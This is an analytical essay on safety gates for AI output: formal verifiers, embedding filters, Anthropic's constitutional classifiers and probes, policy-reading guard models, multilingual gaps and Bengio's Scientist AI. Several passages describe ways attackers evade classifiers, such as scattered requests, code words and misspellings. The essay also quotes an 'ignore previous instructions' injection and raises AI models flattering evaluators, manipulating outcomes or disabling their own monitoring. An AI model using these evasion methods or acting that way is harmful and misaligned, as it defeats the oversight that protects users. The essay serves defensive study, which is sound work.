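Some actions are safe in one situation and dangerous in another, so a list of permitted actions doesn't help much. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others, proposes checking the consequences instead. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the idea, describes three components that stand between a powerful AI and the world. The world model describes mathematically what would happen after each possible output. The safety specification sets out which results are acceptable. The verifier checks that an output meets the specification according to the world model, and the output takes effect only if it passes.

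Suppose an AI runs a cold store for vaccines and proposes to switch off the cooling for 20 minutes while electricity is expensive. The specification requires the store to stay below 8°C. The store is now at 4.5°C, and according to the world model it warms by 0.05°C to 0.15°C a minute without cooling. The highest temperature it can reach is 4.5 + 20 × 0.15 = 7.5°C, so the verifier can prove that the plan is safe. If the plan were for 30 minutes, the store could reach 9°C, so the gatekeeper would reject it, even though the store would reach only 7.5°C at the midpoint rate of 0.1°C a minute.

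The world model in this example is imprecise but sound, meaning that the truth lies somewhere inside the range it gives. A sound model is enough for a guarantee. Where chance is involved, the model can hold a set W of probability distributions that it cannot rule out, and the gatekeeper allows an output a only if

p(harm | a) ≤ ε for every p in W

where ε is the level of risk that people have decided to accept. A proof of this kind might establish that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating.

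### Who vouches for the world model

The cold store proof assumes that the store never warms faster than 0.15°C a minute, which is harder to establish than the arithmetic. If somebody leaves the door open and the store warms by 0.3°C a minute, it reaches 10.5°C in 20 minutes, even though the proof is still valid. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in an essay that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length. He writes that proofs apply only to simplified representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose guarantee covered the logic of its onboard software but not the landing on Mars, or even a short circuit in the computer.

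Proponents accept that every guarantee depends on a model, and they propose two protections. Modellers can make the range wide enough to include what they don't know. The system can also compare its measurements with the model as it runs, and hand over to a simpler, more cautious controller when the two don't match. In the cold store, a thermometer would show within a few minutes that the air was warming too fast, and a plain thermostat would turn the cooling back on. With a reliable fallback, the verifier only needs to show that the thermostat could still rescue the store after the next step or two.

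One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is wrong, because the guarantee depends on an assumption that the monitor checks. The commenter's more serious objection is that it is "risible" to expect sound models to be informative too. A model that only predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be between absolute zero and a million degrees is sound, but no one can prove anything useful with it. For a cold store, engineers can find a range that is both true and narrow. Another commenter on the same post asks how anyone would build a sound and informative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. Anyone building a gatekeeper for a chatbot would need an answer, because the effects of a chatbot's output depend almost entirely on what people do after reading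 it.

The specification is similarly hard to write, because nobody publishes a formal definition of a harmful answer the way vaccine makers publish storage temperatures. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which still requires a definition of harm. She expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her programme therefore funds tools that help people examine specifications for hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks. This work can make a specification clearer and more legitimate, but it won't necessarily make a vague idea precise enough for a verifier.

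### What became of ARIA's gatekeeper

Ammann directs the largest attempt to build these tools, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. When the programme began, ARIA planned to build a gatekeeper, an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It also hoped to persuade the world that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

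The programme has since moved away from both aims. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explains that he cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for uses in the physical world. The original plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous AI off the open market, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes that hypothesis as falsified. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million now supports general tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with the first applications in cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

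ARIA changed course because AI advanced quickly and governments did not agree, and it did so before anyone had built the full system, so none of this shows that a proof-demanding gatekeeper can't work. But the change left the design without the large demonstration it was supposed to get. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first success was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. A firewall is also a gate, but it is much easier to specify because it handles data in fixed formats.

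### Two proposals for ordinary conversation

Chat has no fixed format, so two recent proposals try to apply fixed rules to it by first turning language into numbers. *Verok V6*, by an independent researcher who designs physical infrastructure, has three layers. The model produces text, an observation layer extracts numerical signals from the conversation, and a governance layer uses those signals to block or redirect. The governance layer receives no language, so the proposal describes it as immune to jailbreaks that work by persuasion. An operator can change its settings in a configuration file without retraining the model, for example making them strict for a bank and looser for a school. The announcement reports no tests.

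*Decoupling Intelligence from Governance* gives more detail and does report tests. *Decoupling Intelligence from Governance* (2026) presents the Agreement Validation Interface, or AVI, which stores a company's policies as short written rules. An embedding model, a neural network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converts each rule and each request into 1,024 numbers. AVI then compares the lists:

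similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A rule fires when its similarity to any part of the request exceeds a threshold. In one example, a question about Microsoft's earnings per share scored 0.81 against a rule on disclosing earnings, above the threshold of 0.72. A question about Apple's business segments scored no higher than 0.31 against any rule, and AVI let it through.

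Adding a rule to AVI takes about ten minutes, including drafting and review, and doesn't require retraining a model. The indexing itself takes under five seconds.

For the main test, the researchers took 150 questions about company accounts, attached an invented ban on disclosure to each, and ran the set three times. A language model judged that 83.2% of the answers complied when AVI was in use, compared with 63.7% without it. The model without AVI scored that well mostly because it gave vague answers.

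When a rule fires in the tested version, AVI adds the policy to the model's instructions instead of blocking the request. The model writes the refusal, so the "deterministic" gate depends on the model following the policy. Of the 75 answers that failed, 41 revealed the restricted information in an aside or an example. Another 11 opened with something like "I cannot provide that figure" and then provided it.

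The paper also reports that AVI's filter made no mistakes in detecting forbidden questions. But the test contained only forbidden questions, so the filter had no chance to flag a harmless one by mistake. The claim that it missed nothing is also doubtful, since the paper's appendix attributes 18 of the 75 failures to questions that matched no rule.

A second test, on 201 queries in Russian, did include harmless ones. With 1,000 rules and a threshold of 0.40, the filter caught 134 of 136 provocative queries, but it also flagged 62 of the 65 harmless ones (95.4%). About 68% of its flags were correct, which is about what a gate would achieve by flagging every query. With the threshold raised to 0.55, the filter still caught at least 95% of the provocative queries, but it also still flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. Adding rules will tend to increase false positives, because a query has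 to resemble only one rule to be flagged.

### Where the judgement went

The wording of a request can't change the rules in Verok's governance layer, but it can change the risk score that the observation layer supplies. If an attacker words a request so that it scores 0.2 instead of 0.9, the governance layer will apply its rule correctly to the wrong number. AVI has the same weakness. Its formula is exact and always gives the same text the same score, but that score depends on what an embedding model has learned, from examples of language, to treat as similar. The researchers acknowledge that a rare synonym, a clever misspelling, or a harmful request spread over several innocent messages may get past it. Similarity is also a poor guide to purpose, since a nurse asking how to treat cyanide poisoning and a poisoner asking how to cause it use many of the same words.

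Both proposals have moved the judgement about language into the component that produces the numbers. This has some value, since an auditor can read the final rule and an operator can change it without touching the rest. But a classifier with a threshold offers the same thing. What makes the Command Gate stronger is that the facts it needs can come from somewhere the user can't write to:

| Gate | What the fixed rule checks | Where that comes from | Can a user's wording change it? |
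|---|---|---|---|
| Command Gate on refunds | Amount paid, owner of the order | The shop's records | No |
| Path policy on outside emails | Earlier steps, sensitivity of data | The gate's log and the data's labels | Only if the labels depend on reading text |
| Gatekeeper for a cold store | Highest possible temperature | A thermometer and a world model | No |
| Verok V6 | Numerical signals | A layer that observes the conversation | Yes |
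| AVI | Similarity to written policies | An embedding model that reads the request | Yes |

Fixed rules therefore work well when designers can list the actions and the values each action may take, and can check those values against trustworthy records. Refunds, payments, file access and database changes mostly qualify. A short list of actions isn't enough if one of them takes free text. For example, a rule that lets a model reply to a customer with any text would also let it send a recipe for a nerve agent. "Run this command" has the same problem, because a command can do almost anything the computer can. Bhattarai and Vu exclude free-form execution from their design for this reason, but that also rules out much of what people want from a coding agent.

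A designer can sometimes limit a model's output to a fixed list of texts. A pharmacy's assistant, for example, could choose from 300 approved answers about opening hours, prescriptions and side effects, and a fixed rule could guarantee that it never sends anything else. This would be safe, but the assistant would have to pass any unusual question to a pharmacist. If the assistant writes its own answers, fixed rules can still control whose records it opens and what it orders, but they can't determine whether its advice about mixing two medicines is dangerous. To judge the advice, the gate needs a component that can interpret it, and that component will sometimes be wrong.

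## Gates built from trained classifiers

When a gate has to judge free text, designers usually use a trained classifier. The classifier's quality depends on what its labelled examples cover and how closely the labels follow the operator's policy.

### From fixed categories to written policies

For its older moderation service, OpenAI curates thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text under a written policy and trains a classifier on them. The classifier never receives the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but OpenAI has to train a new one whenever it changes the policy.

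Guard models such as Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, replaced the small classifier with a language model but mostly kept a fixed list of harms. When Mistral, a French AI company, updated the categories in its moderation service, it released a new model and told customers to migrate from the old one. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) criticised earlier guards for usually returning only "safe" or "unsafe", labels that services with different tolerances interpret differently, and for needing the complete answer before they could judge any of it.

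No single list of harms suits every service. For example, Mistral notes that the same text can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Some newer guard models therefore take the policy as part of their input, so the operator can change it without retraining the model. These include Google's ShieldGemma (2024), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) and Mistral's Shieldstral (July 2026). Fixed lists remain common, though. *Shieldstral* (2026) compares eleven guard models, six of which have a fixed list.

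### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic also starts from a written policy, but uses it to generate training examples for its classifiers.

The developers begin by writing a constitution, a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the chemical weapons version, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most dangerous chemicals, and getting round the controls on them. The much longer harmless list includes household chemicals, school experiments and the chemistry of fireworks, as well as innocent activities that sound like entries on the harmful list, such as scaling up farm production or getting into a college laboratory. It also includes phishing scams and counterfeit money, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

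A language model without safety training then writes requests that fit each entry, along with answers to them. Another model removes any refusals, since a polite refusal labelled "harmful" would mislead the classifier. Software multiplies the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak styles, and a model generates further attacks. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.

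Finally, Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token (a word or word fragment) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the gate stops the answer. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the gate stopped the answer too late in 117 cases.

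Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got at least half the detail of an unguarded model on all ten questions. A bug made one report appear to meet that standard by letting up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

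The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was far too strict for a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from the chemical-weapons constitution. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's own training. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed for an answer by 23.7%.

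The 0.38 figure was measured with a narrow constitution. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, refusals came to about 1.74% of traffic. The human attackers never targeted the improved classifiers, so there is weaker evidence that these classifiers resist a determined person than there is for the prototype.

Even a gate that leaks some information may stop a plan with many steps. Sharma and colleagues assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. They also assume that an attacker as good as their best gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. A novice behind the gate would then complete each step with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. A ten-step process would succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 without the gate and 0.77¹⁰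 = 0.07 with it. The calculation probably overstates the gate's effect, because it treats the steps as independent. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, a novice who goes wrong can ask follow-up questions and recover.

### Judging the whole exchange

Further tests showed that attackers can get past a pair of classifiers when one checks only requests and the other checks only answers. Attackers scattered a request through a long and mostly innocent text, or got the model to answer in code words that only the prompt explained. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that such disguises also make the model perform worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. The difference between those two results suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

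Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then rechecks the whole exchange in batches of tokens as the answer grows. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that get answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. It also took 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger classifier now read every answer.

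### A probe that screens everything

To reduce computation, Anthropic first used a small language model to screen traffic and decide what to escalate to a larger one. It then used a linear probe for the screening. The probe reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed, so it adds very little work. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe that reads every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. However, the probe's weights fit only one model's internal activity, so a new model will need a new probe.

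The probe produces a score z at every token. In training, Anthropic averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't stop an answer. There is a harder problem with the labels, because each label describes a complete exchange while the probe has to judge an unfinished one. A harmful answer may open with three harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those paragraphs as harmful too. Anthropic therefore weights each position t by

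w(t) = exp(z(t)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(T))]

where T is the last position. Suppose a harmful answer scores −4, −3 and 2 at three positions. The weights are then about 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991, so almost all of the training pressure falls on the passage that already looks harmful, and the innocent opening can keep its low score. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts nearly all of the pressure on any accidental spike, which is useful because in live use a single spike would cut the answer off.

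When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The gate then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and with a threshold of 0 the answer would continue. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe uses the protected model's internal activity and the classifier uses the text, so they tend to make different mistakes. Combining two text classifiers gave a much smaller improvement over the individual classifiers.

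*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four designs:

| Design | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
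| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic ran the final design in shadow deployment throughout December 2025, recording its decisions on real traffic without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier. The reduction relative to the previous generation is nearly 29-fold, which is still enough to make the once noticeable overhead trivial.

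In the paper's own comparison, the final design cut the refusal rate by only about a third, from the previous generation's 0.073% to 0.05%. The paper also compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but those figures come from different classifiers guarding different models. Both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design, for bounties of up to $35,000, and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but one discovery is too few to estimate the underlying rate well. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty for the design with two text classifiers also produced no universal jailbreaks, but experts working outside the programme with automated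 tools later found some.

### Guard models that read the policy

An operator with a new rule and no training examples needs a different kind of gate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the text to judge, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and then returns a label. OpenAI modeled it on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts for matching those of human experts, not for their consequences.

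This reasoning takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out the text that Safety Reasoner should examine. Safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

Shieldstral does without written reasoning. The operator supplies a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this post encourage readers to cheat in the game?", together with the post and an instruction about how strict to be. The model then assigns raw scores to "yes" and "no" as the next token, and the gate turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

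s = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

If "yes" scores 1.2 and "no" scores 0.4, s is 0.69, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the gate acts. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and produces one token per verdict. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has 20 billion parameters and generates its reasoning as text.

The main difficulty is training a guard to answer the specific question it is given. A guard that has learned only to recognise unpleasant text will answer "yes" to almost any question about an unpleasant message. To prevent this, Mistral trained Shieldstral on many generated pairs that use the same text with different questions. In one pair, a message urges someone to set a house on fire while people sleep. The right answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to a question about a neighbouring category. These pairs made up about 4.4 million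 of the 54.1 million training examples, but they raised the F1 score in a validation test from 61.1% to 84.4%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations that the guard catches, and 100% is perfect.

For the test on unfamiliar rules, Mistral wrote 90 questions based on a separate list of 52 kinds of harm. Other language models wrote the texts, half of which fitted a neighbouring category instead of the one in the question. Shieldstral scored 91.3% and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%. On the questions about physical harm in general, the guards with fixed categories scored between 47% and 70%. They had little chance of doing better, because they don't let anyone specify which harm to check for.

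These rules may not have been very unfamiliar, because ten of the twelve broad groups in the test had a loose counterpart in the training data. The result therefore shows that a guard can follow new boundaries between familiar harms, such as the one between pornography and erotic writing. It is weaker evidence that a guard can follow a new kind of rule, such as a review site's ban on reviews that look fake.

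OpenAI's own test was stricter because it gave the guard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and 43.6%, Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%. These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy. With five policies, a guard that got each one right 85% of the time would score about 44%. Still, an operator who puts a dozen rules into one prompt should expect a mistake on many texts.

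All guard models seem to have difficulty with professional work. *SafePro* (2026) tested whether guards could recognise unsafe instructions for professional tasks. Given a policy written for the purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard did much better than Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges did much better still. They probably have more knowledge of medicine, law and finance, and a policy is little help to a guard without that knowledge.

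Small differences between guards on public benchmarks mean very little. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard tie at an average F1 of 84.9% on text. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that, on manual inspection, many of its guard's apparent false positives were texts that a reasonable person would also have flagged. If the labels are that debatable, a guard that beats another by one point may only agree more closely with the benchmark's annotators.

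### New text instead of new training

An operator whose guard reads its policy can notice a new scam in the morning and have a rule against it running by the afternoon. OpenAI uses this speed when it launches a model, often starting with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns which risks are real. Operators can also borrow rules from one another. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) presents a set of policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts that any developer can give to gpt-oss-safeguard.

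Operators then need skill in drafting policies more than in machine learning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises them on how to word a policy and how long to make it. Suppose a forum bans posts that "encourage" self-harm. With a trained classifier, the people who labelled the examples have already decided whether a sympathetic poem about self-harm counts. A guard that reads the policy has to interpret "encourage" afresh for each post, and may give two similar poems different verdicts.

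*GSPR* (2025) examined 80 errors by a guard that reasons from a policy. In 20 the guard had misread the policy or stretched it too far, and in 17 it had been too restrictive. In another 10 its written reasoning supported one verdict but it returned the other. A written rationale can help an auditor find a badly drafted rule, but it isn't a reliable record of why the guard decided as it did.

New policy text is also easier to release without testing than a new classifier. Training a classifier takes long enough that somebody will usually test it before release, but anyone with access to the prompt can change one word of a policy and alter thousands of verdicts within minutes. A gate counts as locked only if the approved release includes its policy text as well as its weights.

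A policy in the prompt may also be easier for an attacker to override. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard break a system instruction. The smaller version followed the instruction 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend the model. The result therefore doesn't measure how often hostile text changes a verdict, but it gives operators good reason to test that.

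OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model, especially on complex risks. The cost of training and red-teaming a dedicated classifier is easy to justify for a few catastrophic dangers with persistent attackers, but usually not for a forum's rule about cheating in a game.

### Uneven errors across topics

As with the fallback on Fable 5, a low average can hide a high refusal rate for a few users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on questions about chemistry. If 1% of conversations were legitimate chemistry and biology, and all the refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean the gate refused one in twenty of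 them. The refusals are probably less concentrated than that, but the average alone can't rule it out.

Guards can also miss nearly all harmful prompts on a topic outside their categories. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a large version of ShieldGemma flagged only about 6% of English prompts asking for misinformation, and none in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

### Languages

The clearest comparisons between languages use the same conversations in each. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested its open guard model on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The model missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Scores for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and the European languages stayed close to English, so the problem was concentrated in a few languages. *SEALGuard* (2025) used 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, and found that existing guards were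 generally less effective outside English. An exception was a small version of Llama Guard, which stopped only 45% both in English and in the other languages.

Letting the operator write the policy doesn't remove the gap between languages. Shieldstral's F1 score on prompts was 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. But on answers it scored 94.1% in Indonesian, higher than in English. Nearly every other guard in the comparison also did well on Indonesian answers, so those examples were probably easier or more often harmful. F1 scores for different languages are hard to compare unless the test material matches.

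*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that classifiers both over-block and miss harm because they rely too much on vocabulary. The study used pairs of sentences that share a slur or swear word but use it differently, such as to attack a group or to express solidarity. It tested five open systems in eleven languages, and in 51 of the 55 combinations the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling such cases apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between languages grew.

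They also show how a common fairness check, comparing false positive rates across languages, can mislead. A classifier that barely understands a language may flag almost nothing in it. Its false positive rate there will be low, so speakers of that language will appear to be treated best when they are actually the least protected. An operator therefore has to publish missed harms by language as well as false positives.

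The study has limits. It tested the guard models on hate-speech cases, which they weren't built to handle, and it didn't test its proposed remedy, a system that recognises harmful behaviour such as isolating a victim or demanding secrecy. Two of its three authors also work for a company, Tuteliq.

English isn't always the safest language either. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found 22 that were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data. The study concerns the models' own refusals, not separate gates, but it gives reason not to assume that gates are always safer in English.

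### Dialects and groups

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the gates on image generators with prompts in five dialects of English. For dialect speakers, the gates were more restrictive on harmless prompts and let more harmful ones through. Moving the threshold for these users would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

Differences between groups can also come partly from the test. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a language model used to detect hate speech wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. When the researchers compared identical sentences with only the group changed, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Of the 13 false positives, 8 were slurs that members of the group use among themselves, which the test included for only some groups. This explains the higher rate, but people who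 talk that way would still be wrongly blocked. The differences in missed hate speech remained in the same comparison, so uneven protection may be a more persistent problem than uneven false positives.

More balanced training data helps. In *Not Safe for All*, accuracy for the worst-served dialect fell sharply when the researchers trained a classifier only on standard American English, and recovered when they gave each dialect equal weight. Collecting data for every language is much harder. *CREST* (2025) aims to cover 100 languages by grouping similar ones and training on machine translations into only 13. But translated English examples will not include threats or insults that exist only in another language.

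Balanced data can't correct bad labels, either. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets, a bias learned from human annotators. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called fewer of the African American English tweets offensive.

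## Gates built on a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would estimate the consequences of an answer or action and block it if it would make serious harm much more likely. A trained classifier instead judges whether a text looks harmful. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the idea without equations, and Bengio and colleagues turned it into a mathematical argument in 2026.

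A gate needs a capable model to forecast the effects of a capable agent's actions, but an ordinary language model may have acquired goals from its training. Bengio and colleagues attribute such goals to training models to imitate text by people, who write to get what they want, and to rewarding models for answers that evaluators like, which can teach them to flatter or mislead. They hope to avoid both problems by changing the training data and what the training rewards.

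### Separating claims from facts

Contextualization, the first of the design's three stages, rewrites every source as one of two kinds of record. A factual record reports a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proved statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's theory of gravity enters the data as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim, which makes the record true even though the claim is false.

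The model then has to estimate whether the claim itself is true, by asking what would explain somebody's making it. Suppose it starts by giving a food supplement a 10% chance of working, and the seller says that it works. A seller would say so with probability 0.95 if it did work and 0.90 if it didn't, so by Bayes' rule the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 0.105

A seller's claim that a supplement works barely changes a 10% prior probability that it does. If a regulator makes the same claim, and would do so with probability 0.9 for a supplement that works and 0.05 for one that doesn't, the probability rises to 67%. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's plain-language overview, considers an internet flooded with flat-Earth text. An ordinary language model would tend to repeat it, while a model trained on contextualized records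 should only learn more about the people who write it.

Outside mathematics and experimental science, most knowledge reaches a model as people's claims, so it may get little practice with statements expressed as facts about subjects such as history or business. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to consider "x is true" as part of the explanation whenever a record reports that somebody claimed x. They expect the model to favor true statements because one fact can explain why many separate sources agree. A popular myth can also explain that agreement if the sources copied one another, so the model has to learn how errors spread as well. The paper presents this as an assumption for experiments to test.

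Contextualization might also protect a gate from planted instructions. If a web page contains "ignore previous instructions", the gate would receive a record that the page contained those words rather than a command. But Bengio and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their guarantees and acknowledge that an attacker could target the software that does the rewriting. They specify what that software must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Sorting billions of documents would presumably require a language model, which would bring back some of the weaknesses the design is meant to avoid.

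### Training the Predictor

In the second stage, LawZero would train a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The training target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the fixed set of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any of them. The prior gives more weight to simpler causal explanations. The training loss is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly for a problem this large, so the argument for accuracy is about what happens as computing power and data grow.

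Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the evidence and not on the effects those answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example if its data are poor.

A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might matter to a question. Suppose an agent is about to run a script that tidies a company's database, and the gate needs the probability of serious data loss. The Explainer suggests "the script deletes the only backup". The Predictor gives this a 2% chance, and puts the probability of serious loss at 45% if it is true and 0.1% if it is false. The overall probability is then 0.02 × 0.45 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1%. A reviewer can see that most of this risk comes from the possible deletion of the backup, and can check whether the script does that.

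Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor, the component that assigns probabilities, has to be neutral. The Explainer, which makes suggestions, can be creative or even misleading, because the Predictor evaluates whatever it suggests. This argument may underestimate what the Explainer can do by leaving things out. If the Explainer never mentions the backup, the Predictor has to detect the danger without help.

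### Consequence invariance

Rewarding a model for accuracy can produce one that changes the world to make its forecasts more accurate. Suppose a Predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it announces 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 10% of the time. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts give the correct probability, but the 99% forecast has a lower average squared error because the outcome is less uncertain. Its error is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast. A developer who deployed several versions and kept the most accurate would therefore end up with the one that causes bank runs.

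Consequence invariance rules this out. The training objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on the effects of deploying the Predictor's answers, whether those effects are real or only predicted. The Predictor can still learn to forecast these effects. Training can include questions about how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 99%, as long as the answers are scored only against what the fixed data support. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

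Either forecast, 10% or 99%, would come true if published, so something still has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor. The scaffold must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which proposes a way to handle several self-fulfilling forecasts, notes that in this design the problem arises in the scaffold, not the Predictor.

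Formally, consequence invariance is a symmetry. Swapping two futures that share the same past and were equally likely under the prior must not change the training. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A Predictor with this symmetry has to treat "up from 3" exactly like "down from −3". It therefore can't steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, because at 0 it would have to favour up over down. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

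So the symmetry protects only against outcomes that have equally likely alternatives. A future in which an AI has disabled its own monitoring has no obvious alternative of this kind, so the formal property may offer little protection against it. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They also concede that the property is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. An auditor would find the informal requirement easier to verify, by reading the training code and the records of how the developer chose each version.

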